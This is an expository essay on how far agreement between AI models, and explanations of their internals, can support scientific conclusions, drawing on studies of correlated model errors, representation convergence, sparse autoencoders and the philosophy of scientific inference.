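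Shared errors reduce the value of asking more models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for this. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured errors in rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The table applies the formula to all three.

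| Task | Number of answers | Error correlation | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better response, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the better response, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Adding models soon stops helping, because models with correlation ρ can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

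These figures describe how much information an average contains, and Hossain and colleagues warn that they don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their test, the three leading models had strongly correlated errors, but their majority vote was right 93% of the time, more often than a more varied group's vote. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84% and the best single model scored 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

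Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable solution. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had about as many errors in common as leading models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also found no benefit from choosing a checker from a different family. Mixing leading models with small open ones worked better, with an error correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. However, a small model may not follow a difficult explanation.

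Several models can help check an argument even though they share errors. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi writes that he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. A valid objection is useful whichever model raises it, and he doesn't count the models' agreement as independent confirmation.

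### A stronger test

Testing explanations on new problems would be the clearest improvement. Pal and colleagues gave models an explanation of a problem and then asked them about the same problem, so a hint that helped only with that problem could score as well as a general rule. Schut and colleagues avoided this in chess by testing their student networks on positions the networks had not trained on.

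The rule-finding questions would suit such a test. Suppose a model is given the list 9, 16, 36 and the output 4. The rule "take the square root of the smallest even number" fits, and so does "divide the second number by 4". Five models might all accept the second rule if they saw only this example. On the list 25, 7, 64, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 1.75, so one new case with a known answer would show which rule is right. For the medical questions, researchers could use an explanation for one patient to calculate the same score for another. The explanation would still help if it gave a correct formula, but not if it gave only the first patient's numbers.

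Hong and Roth (2026) take a step in this direction in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave three models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage of text. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict a model's answer to the second question, with or without that model's explanation of its first answer. Llama's chain of thought made predictions of Llama's own answers 24.0 percentage points more accurate. It also improved predictions of the other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit carried over to the other models, and the rest seems to have been specific to Llama.

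That comparison separates general information from a model's own habits better than consistency alone does. But it measures how well one can predict models' answers, whether or not those answers are right. The two questions can also be very similar. In one example, the explanation already said that the passage did not mention the office the second question asked about.

A good test would also need a comparison with false explanations. Researchers could write a wrong version of each explanation, matched for length and style, and measure how much more accurate the models are with the true one. If the models agree with each other equally often with either version, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its truth. Researchers should also separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones, and compare each with the level expected by chance given the models'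 accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right on 81% of questions.

The readers should include models that took no part in writing the explanation. Pal and colleagues found that two models agreed more when one of them had written the explanation, and their ensembles used the same models as writers and readers. Researchers would also have to test the readers on questions with known answers, to measure how often they make the same mistakes, before deciding how much to trust their agreement.

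Finally, one group of people should solve new problems after reading the explanation, while others solve them after reading the false version or nothing. Doctors could do this with unfamiliar risk scores. Testing people matters because models can respond to cues that mean nothing to us, such as Gemma's odd synonym "lack".

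## If separately trained models form the same internal concept, is it real?

When models trained on the same text agree, the text may have produced the agreement. Researchers can avoid this by training several networks separately and looking inside each one for the same concept. If networks that started from different random weights all form the concept, it may come from the problem they were trained to solve, but their agreement doesn't prove this.

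Convergence of this kind is good evidence that a concept didn't arise by chance. If a network has a one-in-ten chance of forming some arbitrary concept, five independent networks will all form it only once in 100,000 times. But convergence doesn't help distinguish a real pattern from a quirk in the data, such as the bright line from the invented hospital's old scanner. If each network trained on those scans has a 90% chance of learning the line, all five will learn it 59% of the time, as often as they would learn a real sign of disease that was equally easy to detect.

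### Adding around a clock

Modular addition is the best-understood case. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. Mathematicians understand this arithmetic completely, so researchers can compare what a network learns with its known structure.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorised those pairs, but only after about 10,000 rounds of training did it answer the other pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method:

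1. The network places each number t on a circle at the angle wₖt, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines the positions of a and b to find the position of a + b, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

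One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers land close to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores easily rules it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the researchers removed these five, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

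Other networks found the same circular method but used different frequencies. One network trained on addition modulo 109 used 6, 7, 22 and 25, while another used 13, 23, 39 and 45. The frequencies are therefore a quirk of the training run, but the method looked like a pattern in the problem.

### A second method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the network could produce a different method. They gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and Pizza to the new one. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between a and b. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway points of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on a single line through the centre, and every other total has its own line. The network identifies the total from the line that the halfway point is on.

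The scores for the two methods are

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, so it can't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles. A Pizza network answered 91.4% of questions correctly with three circles, but 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with one.

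Networks using either method answered perfectly. The method a network learned depended on the strength of its attention mechanism, which can multiply parts of the input together. The Clock needs multiplication, but the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute. Networks with strong attention therefore learned the Clock, and those with weak attention learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

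Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that answered perfectly, only 34% had clearly circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues used a strict definition of a circle, which may explain some of the difference.

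### The level of description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones.

Two networks could add numbers modulo 6 in different ways. One might place the numbers 0 to 5 on a circle, 60° apart. To add 4 and 5, it would add 240° and 300°, which comes to 180° after a full turn, the position of 3. The other might use two circles, one with two positions for even and odd, and one with three positions for the remainders on division by 3. For 4 + 5, these circles would show that the total is odd and divisible by 3, and the only such number from 0 to 5 is 3.

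Both networks place numbers on one or more circles, add the positions, and choose the answer that fits every circle. At that level of description, they use the same method, even though they have no circles in common.

With a modulus of 66, a network unit that uses frequency 11 responds identically to 0, 6 and 12, because it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, a unit with the same frequency can't form exact groups, but its values for 0, 6 and 12 are close, at 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call these approximate groups "approximate cosets" and argue that networks combine several of them to narrow down the answer.

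A description this general could fit almost anything, so it needs to yield predictions that could turn out false. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with trainable number representations or more than one hidden layer behaved this way. With a modulus of 66, every type of network they tested also tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

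An overlapping team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and found that the first-layer values formed nearly the same flat disc in both. They concluded that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't occur naturally. But Zhong and colleagues had based their distinction mainly on the networks' output scores, so two networks could well look alike in the first layer and still differ later.

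| What one compares | Do separately trained networks match? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies | No |
| How the network combines a and b | Zhong and colleagues found two methods, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues essentially one |
| Whether it narrows down the answer with approximate groups | Yes, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The answers | Yes, if the networks are accurate |

Any two accurate networks match if they are described loosely enough, and almost none match if they are described in enough detail, so claiming that models have converged means little without specifying the level of detail. In modular addition, mathematicians can also confirm that the groups are part of the problem itself. Comparing networks alone could not confirm the same for a new medical concept.

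### Features that fail to reappear

Language models are much harder to compare. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained from different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of the neurons, the individual numbers in a model's internal representations, consistently responded to the same text in different versions. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing such neurons changed the models' predictions far more than removing all the others.

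Individual neurons may be the wrong thing to compare, because most have no single meaning. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared larger structures in four small models and found them very similar, although the details differed. Researchers can also compare the features of sparse autoencoders, but those features depend on the autoencoder's own random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features differ. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two directions were within about 45° of each other, which is close in a space with so many dimensions.

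The autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. Those for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

The language model was the same each time, so these differences come from the autoencoders. Some of the unshared features still had convincing explanations, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". A researcher who trained one autoencoder and named its features could not have told which would reappear in another. Smaller autoencoders are more consistent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched for autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54.5% for those with 32,768.

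In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to study which features reappear. About 52% of the features in a given autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the others, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the layer's representation. They more often stood for phrases or broad meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

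As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same part of the representation space in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided it up differently, much as two maps of the same town can have grids drawn at different angles. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore be an arbitrary way of dividing up something that the model does represent.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, but many still received convincing automatic explanations. Checking whether a feature reappears can therefore identify a meaningless feature even when its explanation is convincing. However, a feature that reappears in all 96 autoencoders has still been shown to exist in only one copy of GPT-2, which may have learned it from a quirk in its training text.

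### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one model learns from text and another from images. They think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. If they are right, convergence between very different models would be strong evidence that a concept is real.

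*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Many measures of similarity give higher scores to wider models, whose representations contain more numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

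To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, for example by pairing each picture with the wrong caption, and recalculated the similarity. They repeated this many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled data typically produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations.

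Convergence remained in measures based on nearest neighbours. These measures take the k items closest to a given item in each model and count how many the two models share. With 1,000 items and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance, however wide they are. Gröger and colleagues found that the neighbours in large models increasingly match, but the distances between items do not. For instance, two models might both place a photo of a cat near one of a dog, but at different distances.

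This is much weaker convergence than the original hypothesis suggests, but it could still help find concepts, because a concept groups similar cases together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global results is hard to interpret.

Others dispute that agreement between models shows a concept is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are similar but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. For example, if a feature in one of the pneumonia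 networks were active both for signs of pneumonia and for images from Mount Sinai, it could stand for the disease, the hospital or either one. Finding the same feature in a second network would not show which.

### Models of matter

Scientific models offer a better test because researchers can compare their predictions with known physical quantities. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, while others use the positions of its atoms in space.

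The models' representations were often similar despite these differences. Some models that take strings as input were more similar to models that use atomic positions than the best-matched language and vision models are to each other. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best model. Edamadaka and colleagues compared only each model's last hidden layer, so the results can't come from searching many layers for a good match.

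This is fairly good evidence of a shared pattern in chemistry, because a quirk of how one model's inputs are written should not appear in a model with completely different inputs. But strings and atomic positions contain much of the same information about small molecules, and many of the materials models learned from the same datasets. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design.

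Models can agree closely even when they perform poorly. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large, complex molecules unlike their training data, nearly all did badly but represented almost the same information. By measures that compare whole representations, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials. The models were the same in both tests, so their width can't easily explain the difference in agreement. The researchers conclude that the models had fallen back on representations that reflect their design and lack important chemical information.

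Agreement between models is therefore most convincing where they are also accurate, but an accurate model doesn't always agree with the others. MACE-OFF, for example, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of other strong models. It did much worse than one of them on a more varied set of molecules, which suggests that its representation was less general. A model could also be unusual because it had learned something the others had missed, and it would then do worse on a test of convergence.

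### When two agents must share a concept

These studies measure convergence but do not explain when to expect it. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell identify conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept can be translated from another agent's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about what they observe but may use different internal variables, called latents.

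Suppose a machine punches two buttons, each of a random size, from the same sheet of plastic. Call the buttons X₁ and X₂, and let Alice's variable Λ be the colour of the sheet. This variable meets two conditions.

**Mediation.** Once Alice knows the colour, one button tells her nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy.** She can work out the colour from either button alone:

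Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can calculate it from any variable of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. For example, if Bob keeps track of the colour, plus the size of the first button, Alice can read the colour from his variable. Bob can't leave out the colour, because both buttons reveal it and his variable has to account for everything the buttons have in common.

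The converse is also true. Bob could use the first button as his variable, since it trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice could then calculate her variable from Bob's only if the first button reveals it, and the same goes for the second. So if Alice's variable meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, she isn't guaranteed to be able to calculate it from Bob's.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can work it out from any large region, and once you know it, the details of one region don't help you predict those of a distant one. The bias of a die meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, because you can't learn much about the bias from a single roll. If you group the rolls into two batches of a thousand, the bias comes much closer to meeting both. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are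 only approximately met.

The result gives a reason to expect different minds to share some concepts, but its assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. Real models differ in both respects, and some problems have no natural latent. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable contains the information, possibly in a form too complicated for any person to extract.

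A natural latent also doesn't have to be what a scientist is looking for. In the pneumonia study, most individual regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source. The source therefore comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, although it doesn't account for everything the regions share. Different networks could easily converge on the source, which is a real property of the images, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about how pneumonia looks.

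### A weakness that Go programs share

Separately trained models can also learn the same mistake. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that the superhuman Go program KataGo could badly misjudge groups of stones that form a circle. Other top Go programs shared this weakness, though a competent amateur would not make the same mistake.

Go programs may agree because they have something in common, such as similar network designs or training on games against themselves. Comparing one program with another, as Cerioli and colleagues did with KataGo and Leela Zero, can't reveal an error that both make, but playing out the position can, because the rules of Go determine which stones are captured regardless of what the programs predicted.

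## What evidence allows a step from the model to the world?

Most sciences have no test as decisive as playing out a position in Go. A researcher with an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it may still not know whether the explanation is true of the world. Philosophers largely agree that the researcher needs something more, but disagree about what.

### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

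In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that accuracy and faithfulness, even together, never give knowledge of how a phenomenon works. Researchers check accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works.

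Testing on outside data exposed the COVID-19 detectors that relied on left/right markers, but a confounder (a third factor that produces a misleading association) is much harder to catch if it is present in every dataset. The way staff position patients for an X-ray may be an example, because it was related to the diagnosis in both datasets in the COVID-19 study.

If staff always X-ray sick patients in one position and healthy patients in another, a network that detects the disease and a network that detects the position will make identical predictions. Adding data from more hospitals with the same practice won't show which of the two a network detects. A single sick patient in the healthy patients' position would distinguish them, but the data include no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward that positions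 everyone the same way. Both require knowledge about X-rays that didn't come from the network.

In Oh and Jin's last case, there is no confounder and the model is right about every possible input, but it still may not work the way the world does. For example, one program can calculate a factorial by multiplying upwards from 1, while another works down from the given number and postpones the multiplication until it reaches 1. Both give 5,040 for 7. If nature used one method and the model used the other, a faithful explanation of the model would be false of nature. If the methods happened to match, a scientist who believed the explanation would be right only by luck.

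This argument applies to claims about causes and mechanisms, which Oh and Jin call "how-actually" claims. It does not affect purely predictive claims, such as the claim that patients with tumour cells beside fat die sooner. Oh and Jin also accept that a model can provide "how-possibly" claims, which are candidates for further study. But they argue that even a candidate needs some outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test it, because an explanation can be faithful to the model and still describe an artefact of the training data.

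### Building the structure in

Posner and colleagues agree that interpretability studies the model and not the world, and propose changing the models. Their "mechanistic world models" would consist of reusable mechanisms, each with some entities and a rule for how they change. If a model had to work like the world, a faithful explanation of it might describe the world too. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment on planetary orbits, similarly argues that inductive biases, the assumptions behind a network's design and training, guide what it learns.

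Oh and Jin reply that any such constraint is already a claim about the world, which researchers make when they design the model. This objection applies only partly to the network that learned the law of springs. Its designers had assumed that particles act on each other in pairs and that the effects add up, so they could not have discovered either fact from the network. But the network learned the force law from the data. The designers could check that law because they had written the simulation. Someone studying an unknown force would have to check the learned law with new measurements.

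If someone has already proposed a structure, researchers can test whether a model has learned it. Vafa and colleagues did this with a simple world in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. From the left end, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to the second position. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move, and its top prediction was always legal. They then trained it further on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the agent's position.

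A network that had learned the idea of position should have treated the two sequences alike. The transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). This tests for a concept much better than accuracy on the original task does. But the researchers had to know about the positions first, and the result is still only about the network, since a model could pass such a test for a structure that the real world doesn't have.

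### Opacity or missing evidence?

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning from neural networks is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people assume instead that the main obstacle is our inability to see how the networks work. She points out that a climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which of two factorial programs it runs, even though the programs work differently inside.

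Her main example is a model that anyone can understand completely. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other type. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own type. This showed how mild individual preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. Studies didn't provide evidence that such preferences are a real cause until the early 1990s, and that evidence was limited.

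Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence connecting it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photos of moles | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Mixed, because the network seems to rely partly on which tests doctors had ordered |
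| Whether people identify as gay, from dating-site photos | Very weak as support for the hormonal theory that its developers wanted to test, because the network also responds to grooming and photo conventions |

High accuracy doesn't make up for weak evidence linking a model to the world. The face network had this weakness even though it scored an AUC of 0.91 for men when it had five photos of each person. Sullivan is right that a complete description of the network's weights would not support the hormonal theory. But her examples also show why opacity matters. People could tell that the links were weak only because they had some idea of what the networks were using. Such problems would be easier to find in less opaque networks.

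Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this comparison gives machine-learning models too large a role in explanation. Unlike a toy model such as Schelling's checkerboard, a machine-learning model is based on data from the start. Scientists usually lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns it finds, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty.

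Jensen's description fits the tumour cells beside fat better than Sullivan's does. Data from thousands of patients support the link between direct contact with fat and survival, but nobody has established why the contact matters. Boge and Mosig make a similar objection about AlphaFold2, which is well supported by evidence but still lacks a mechanism. The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. A doctor needs only a well-supported link to know which patients are at risk, but a biologist also needs the mechanism to develop a treatment.

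### An explanation as an estimate

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, take a more statistical approach, treating an explanation as an estimate of something in the process that generated the data, so that researchers can work out how far off it might be. They distinguish this from auditing a model, where an auditor may want to know how the model responds to a patient who could not exist, even though the answer teaches a scientist nothing about real patients.

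In one example, a fictional researcher, Laura, wants to know how Portuguese pupils' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese. She trains a network to predict the mathematics grade from everything in her dataset, including age and parents' education. Its average squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. No single weight in the network describes the relationship between the two grades, so she averages the network's predictions over all pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

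Let m be the best possible predictor, m̂ the network she actually trained, and g the averaging step if she had unlimited data. She has only a finite sample, so she calculates ĝ instead. Her answer can then be wrong in two ways:

model error = (g(m) − g(m̂))²

estimation error = (g(m̂) − ĝ(m̂))²

If she could repeat the study many times, the estimation error would on average equal the variance of her calculation, because ĝ has no systematic bias. The average model error has two parts:

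average model error = bias² + variance

Suppose pupils who score 12 in Portuguese average 10 in mathematics. Networks trained on different samples predict 10.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their average squared error is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. Laura can measure the 0.36 by retraining the network on new samples. She can't measure the 0.25 without knowing the true average, and training a hundred more networks would only give her a more precise estimate of their average prediction, 10.5.

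Freiesleben and colleagues calculated confidence bands for Laura's answer. The bands were narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and much wider outside that range, where there was little data. But bands that include the model error are valid only if the bias is zero, an assumption the researchers call strong and untestable. The calculation can still show that an explanation is too uncertain to interpret even under favourable assumptions.

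Even a perfect estimate would describe only an association, not show that better teaching in Portuguese raises grades in mathematics. Posner and colleagues recall a classic example from the philosophy of science. If you know the angle of the sun, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the height. A network could learn either rule and be perfectly accurate, even though the flagpole causes the shadow and not the other way around.

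### Does a hypothesis need a faithful explanation?

Philosophers have long distinguished how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. So scientists may take a hypothesis from an opaque model, as long as independent work justifies it. For example, the proof about the natural slope of knots doesn't depend on the network that led mathematicians to the result. An unfaithful explanation of the network would have been just as useful if it had singled out the same three quantities.

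*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations of AI models can still provide justified scientific insights if researchers define the explanations' limits and test their reliability. It notes that human experts, too, often make good decisions and then explain inaccurately how they reached them.

Outside mathematics, the source of a hypothesis can affect how strongly passing a test supports it, because tests can give wrong results. Suppose a test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, and researchers apply it to 1,000 suggestions from each of two methods.

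| Share of suggestions that are true | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Chance that a passing hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 14% |

Under the same test, a hypothesis that passes is far more likely to be true if it came from the first method. Researchers therefore have a reason to care where their hypotheses come from, even if they plan to test them all. A faithful explanation improves the odds only if the model has learned something true. For example, the faithful explanation was misleading in the invented hospital with two scanners.

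An explanation must be faithful to the model when someone uses the model's accuracy as evidence for a hypothesis. "The network predicts the disease and relies on thickened tissue, so thickened tissue is a sign of the disease" is a poor argument if the network doesn't rely on thickened tissue. In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) wants scientists to find out which data a successful model relied on and investigate where this differs from existing knowledge. He requires the account of the model to be accurate, reproducible and understandable.

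Mengaldo also assumes that the model has learned causes rather than correlations, though this is often what a scientist wants to find out. He acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong and that scientists could then follow false leads. His proposal is therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whether a finding is true.

### What each test rules out

Boge and Mosig argue that an explanation based on AI should meet the same standard as any other scientific explanation, and so make predictions that could turn out wrong. They draw on the philosopher Schupbach, who holds that a good test produces evidence that one explanation predicts and a rival rules out. For example, when Robert Brown saw pollen granules jittering in water, a vital force could have explained the motion. He then saw the same motion in particles of lifeless material, which a vital force could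 not explain.

Suppose a doctor thinks the bright line is equally likely to be a sign of disease or to come from the old scanner. More scans from the same hospital would probably show the same association under either explanation, so the odds would stay at 50:50. If the line comes from the disease, it should appear on both images when the doctor scans the same patients on both machines. If that result has a 95% probability under the disease explanation and a 5% probability under the scanner explanation, seeing it raises the probability of the disease explanation from 50% to 95%.

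The table arranges the main tests by the rival explanation that each can rule out, roughly from the easiest to the most decisive.

| Test | What it can rule out | What can survive | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | That the complex model found something a simple rule misses | Bias in the data, which affects both | Science and mathematics |
| Retraining | An accident of one training run | Bias in the data or the encoding | Science and mathematics |
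| Changed encoding | A pattern created by how the inputs are written | Bias in the data | Science and mathematics |
| New cases from the same source | A coincidence in the first sample | A confounder in that source | Science and mathematics |
| Data from elsewhere | A local confounder | A confounder common to all the places | Mainly science |
| Intervention | A confounder, even one nobody has thought of | Side effects of the intervention | Science |
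| Proof | Any exception to the theorem | Nothing, if the assumptions hold | Mathematics |

A bias in one source of data can affect any test that uses only that source, and it can also lead models trained on the same data to agree.

Researchers can easily forget simple baselines, though they take little effort to run. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of stress in the rock. They found that a few other measures of stress explained most of the network's result, so an opaque model seemed to have produced a new physical insight.

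Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, pointed out that members of the same team had already obtained about 0.85 from those measures in 2017, without the network. They matched the network's 13,451 adjustable numbers with a formula that had two. A formula based on measured quantities did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

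Here r is the distance from the part of the fault that broke and d is the average slip along it, both in metres. With a slip of 1 metre, a place 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a place 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. These scores rank places and are not literal probabilities, since only 5.4% of the places that scored above 0.5 had aftershocks. The comparison removes the reason for crediting the network with a discovery, though it doesn't refute the stress measures. Anyone can also see from the formula that aftershocks are more likely close to the fault and after a large slip.

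The conclusion researchers can draw from an intervention depends on what they change. If they swap a marker on an X-ray and the prediction changes, they have shown that the network uses the marker, but they have learned nothing about the patient. To test a claim about the world, they have to change something in the world, as the brain researchers did when they wrote new stories for people to read in the scanner. Even then, the stories about bad food may have had the expected effect for some other reason.

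Mathematicians can retrain a network, change the encoding or try new cases, but none of these proves a general theorem, as the false first conjecture about the natural slope showed. Sullivan notes that explanations in mathematics may need support other than empirical evidence. A proof provides that support, but only under its assumptions. A theorem about the equations of fluid flow holds for the equations, but only experiments can show how well real water follows them.

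### Screening a thousand features

When researchers extract thousands of features from a model and test each against a disease, one danger is coincidence. If they test 1,000 features that have no real connection with the disease, and accept any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. If they retest those 50 on new patients, two or three will pass again, and usually none will pass a third test on another sample.

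The other danger is a confounder. Suppose another feature records whether staff scanned the patient in bed. Being scanned in bed doesn't affect the disease, but frail people are more likely both to be scanned in bed and to develop the disease. Each sample contains 1,000 patients, half of them frail.

| Group | Scanned in bed | Not scanned in bed | Develop the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 frail patients | 400 | 100 | 30% |
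| 500 other patients | 100 | 400 | 10% |

Of the 500 patients scanned in bed, 120 frail patients and 10 others develop the disease, which is 26%. Among the rest, 30 frail patients and 40 others develop it, which is 14%. The 12-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the feature will pass a significance test at the 5% level more than 99% of the time. It will pass as often in a second and third sample if the hospitals they come from have the same habits.

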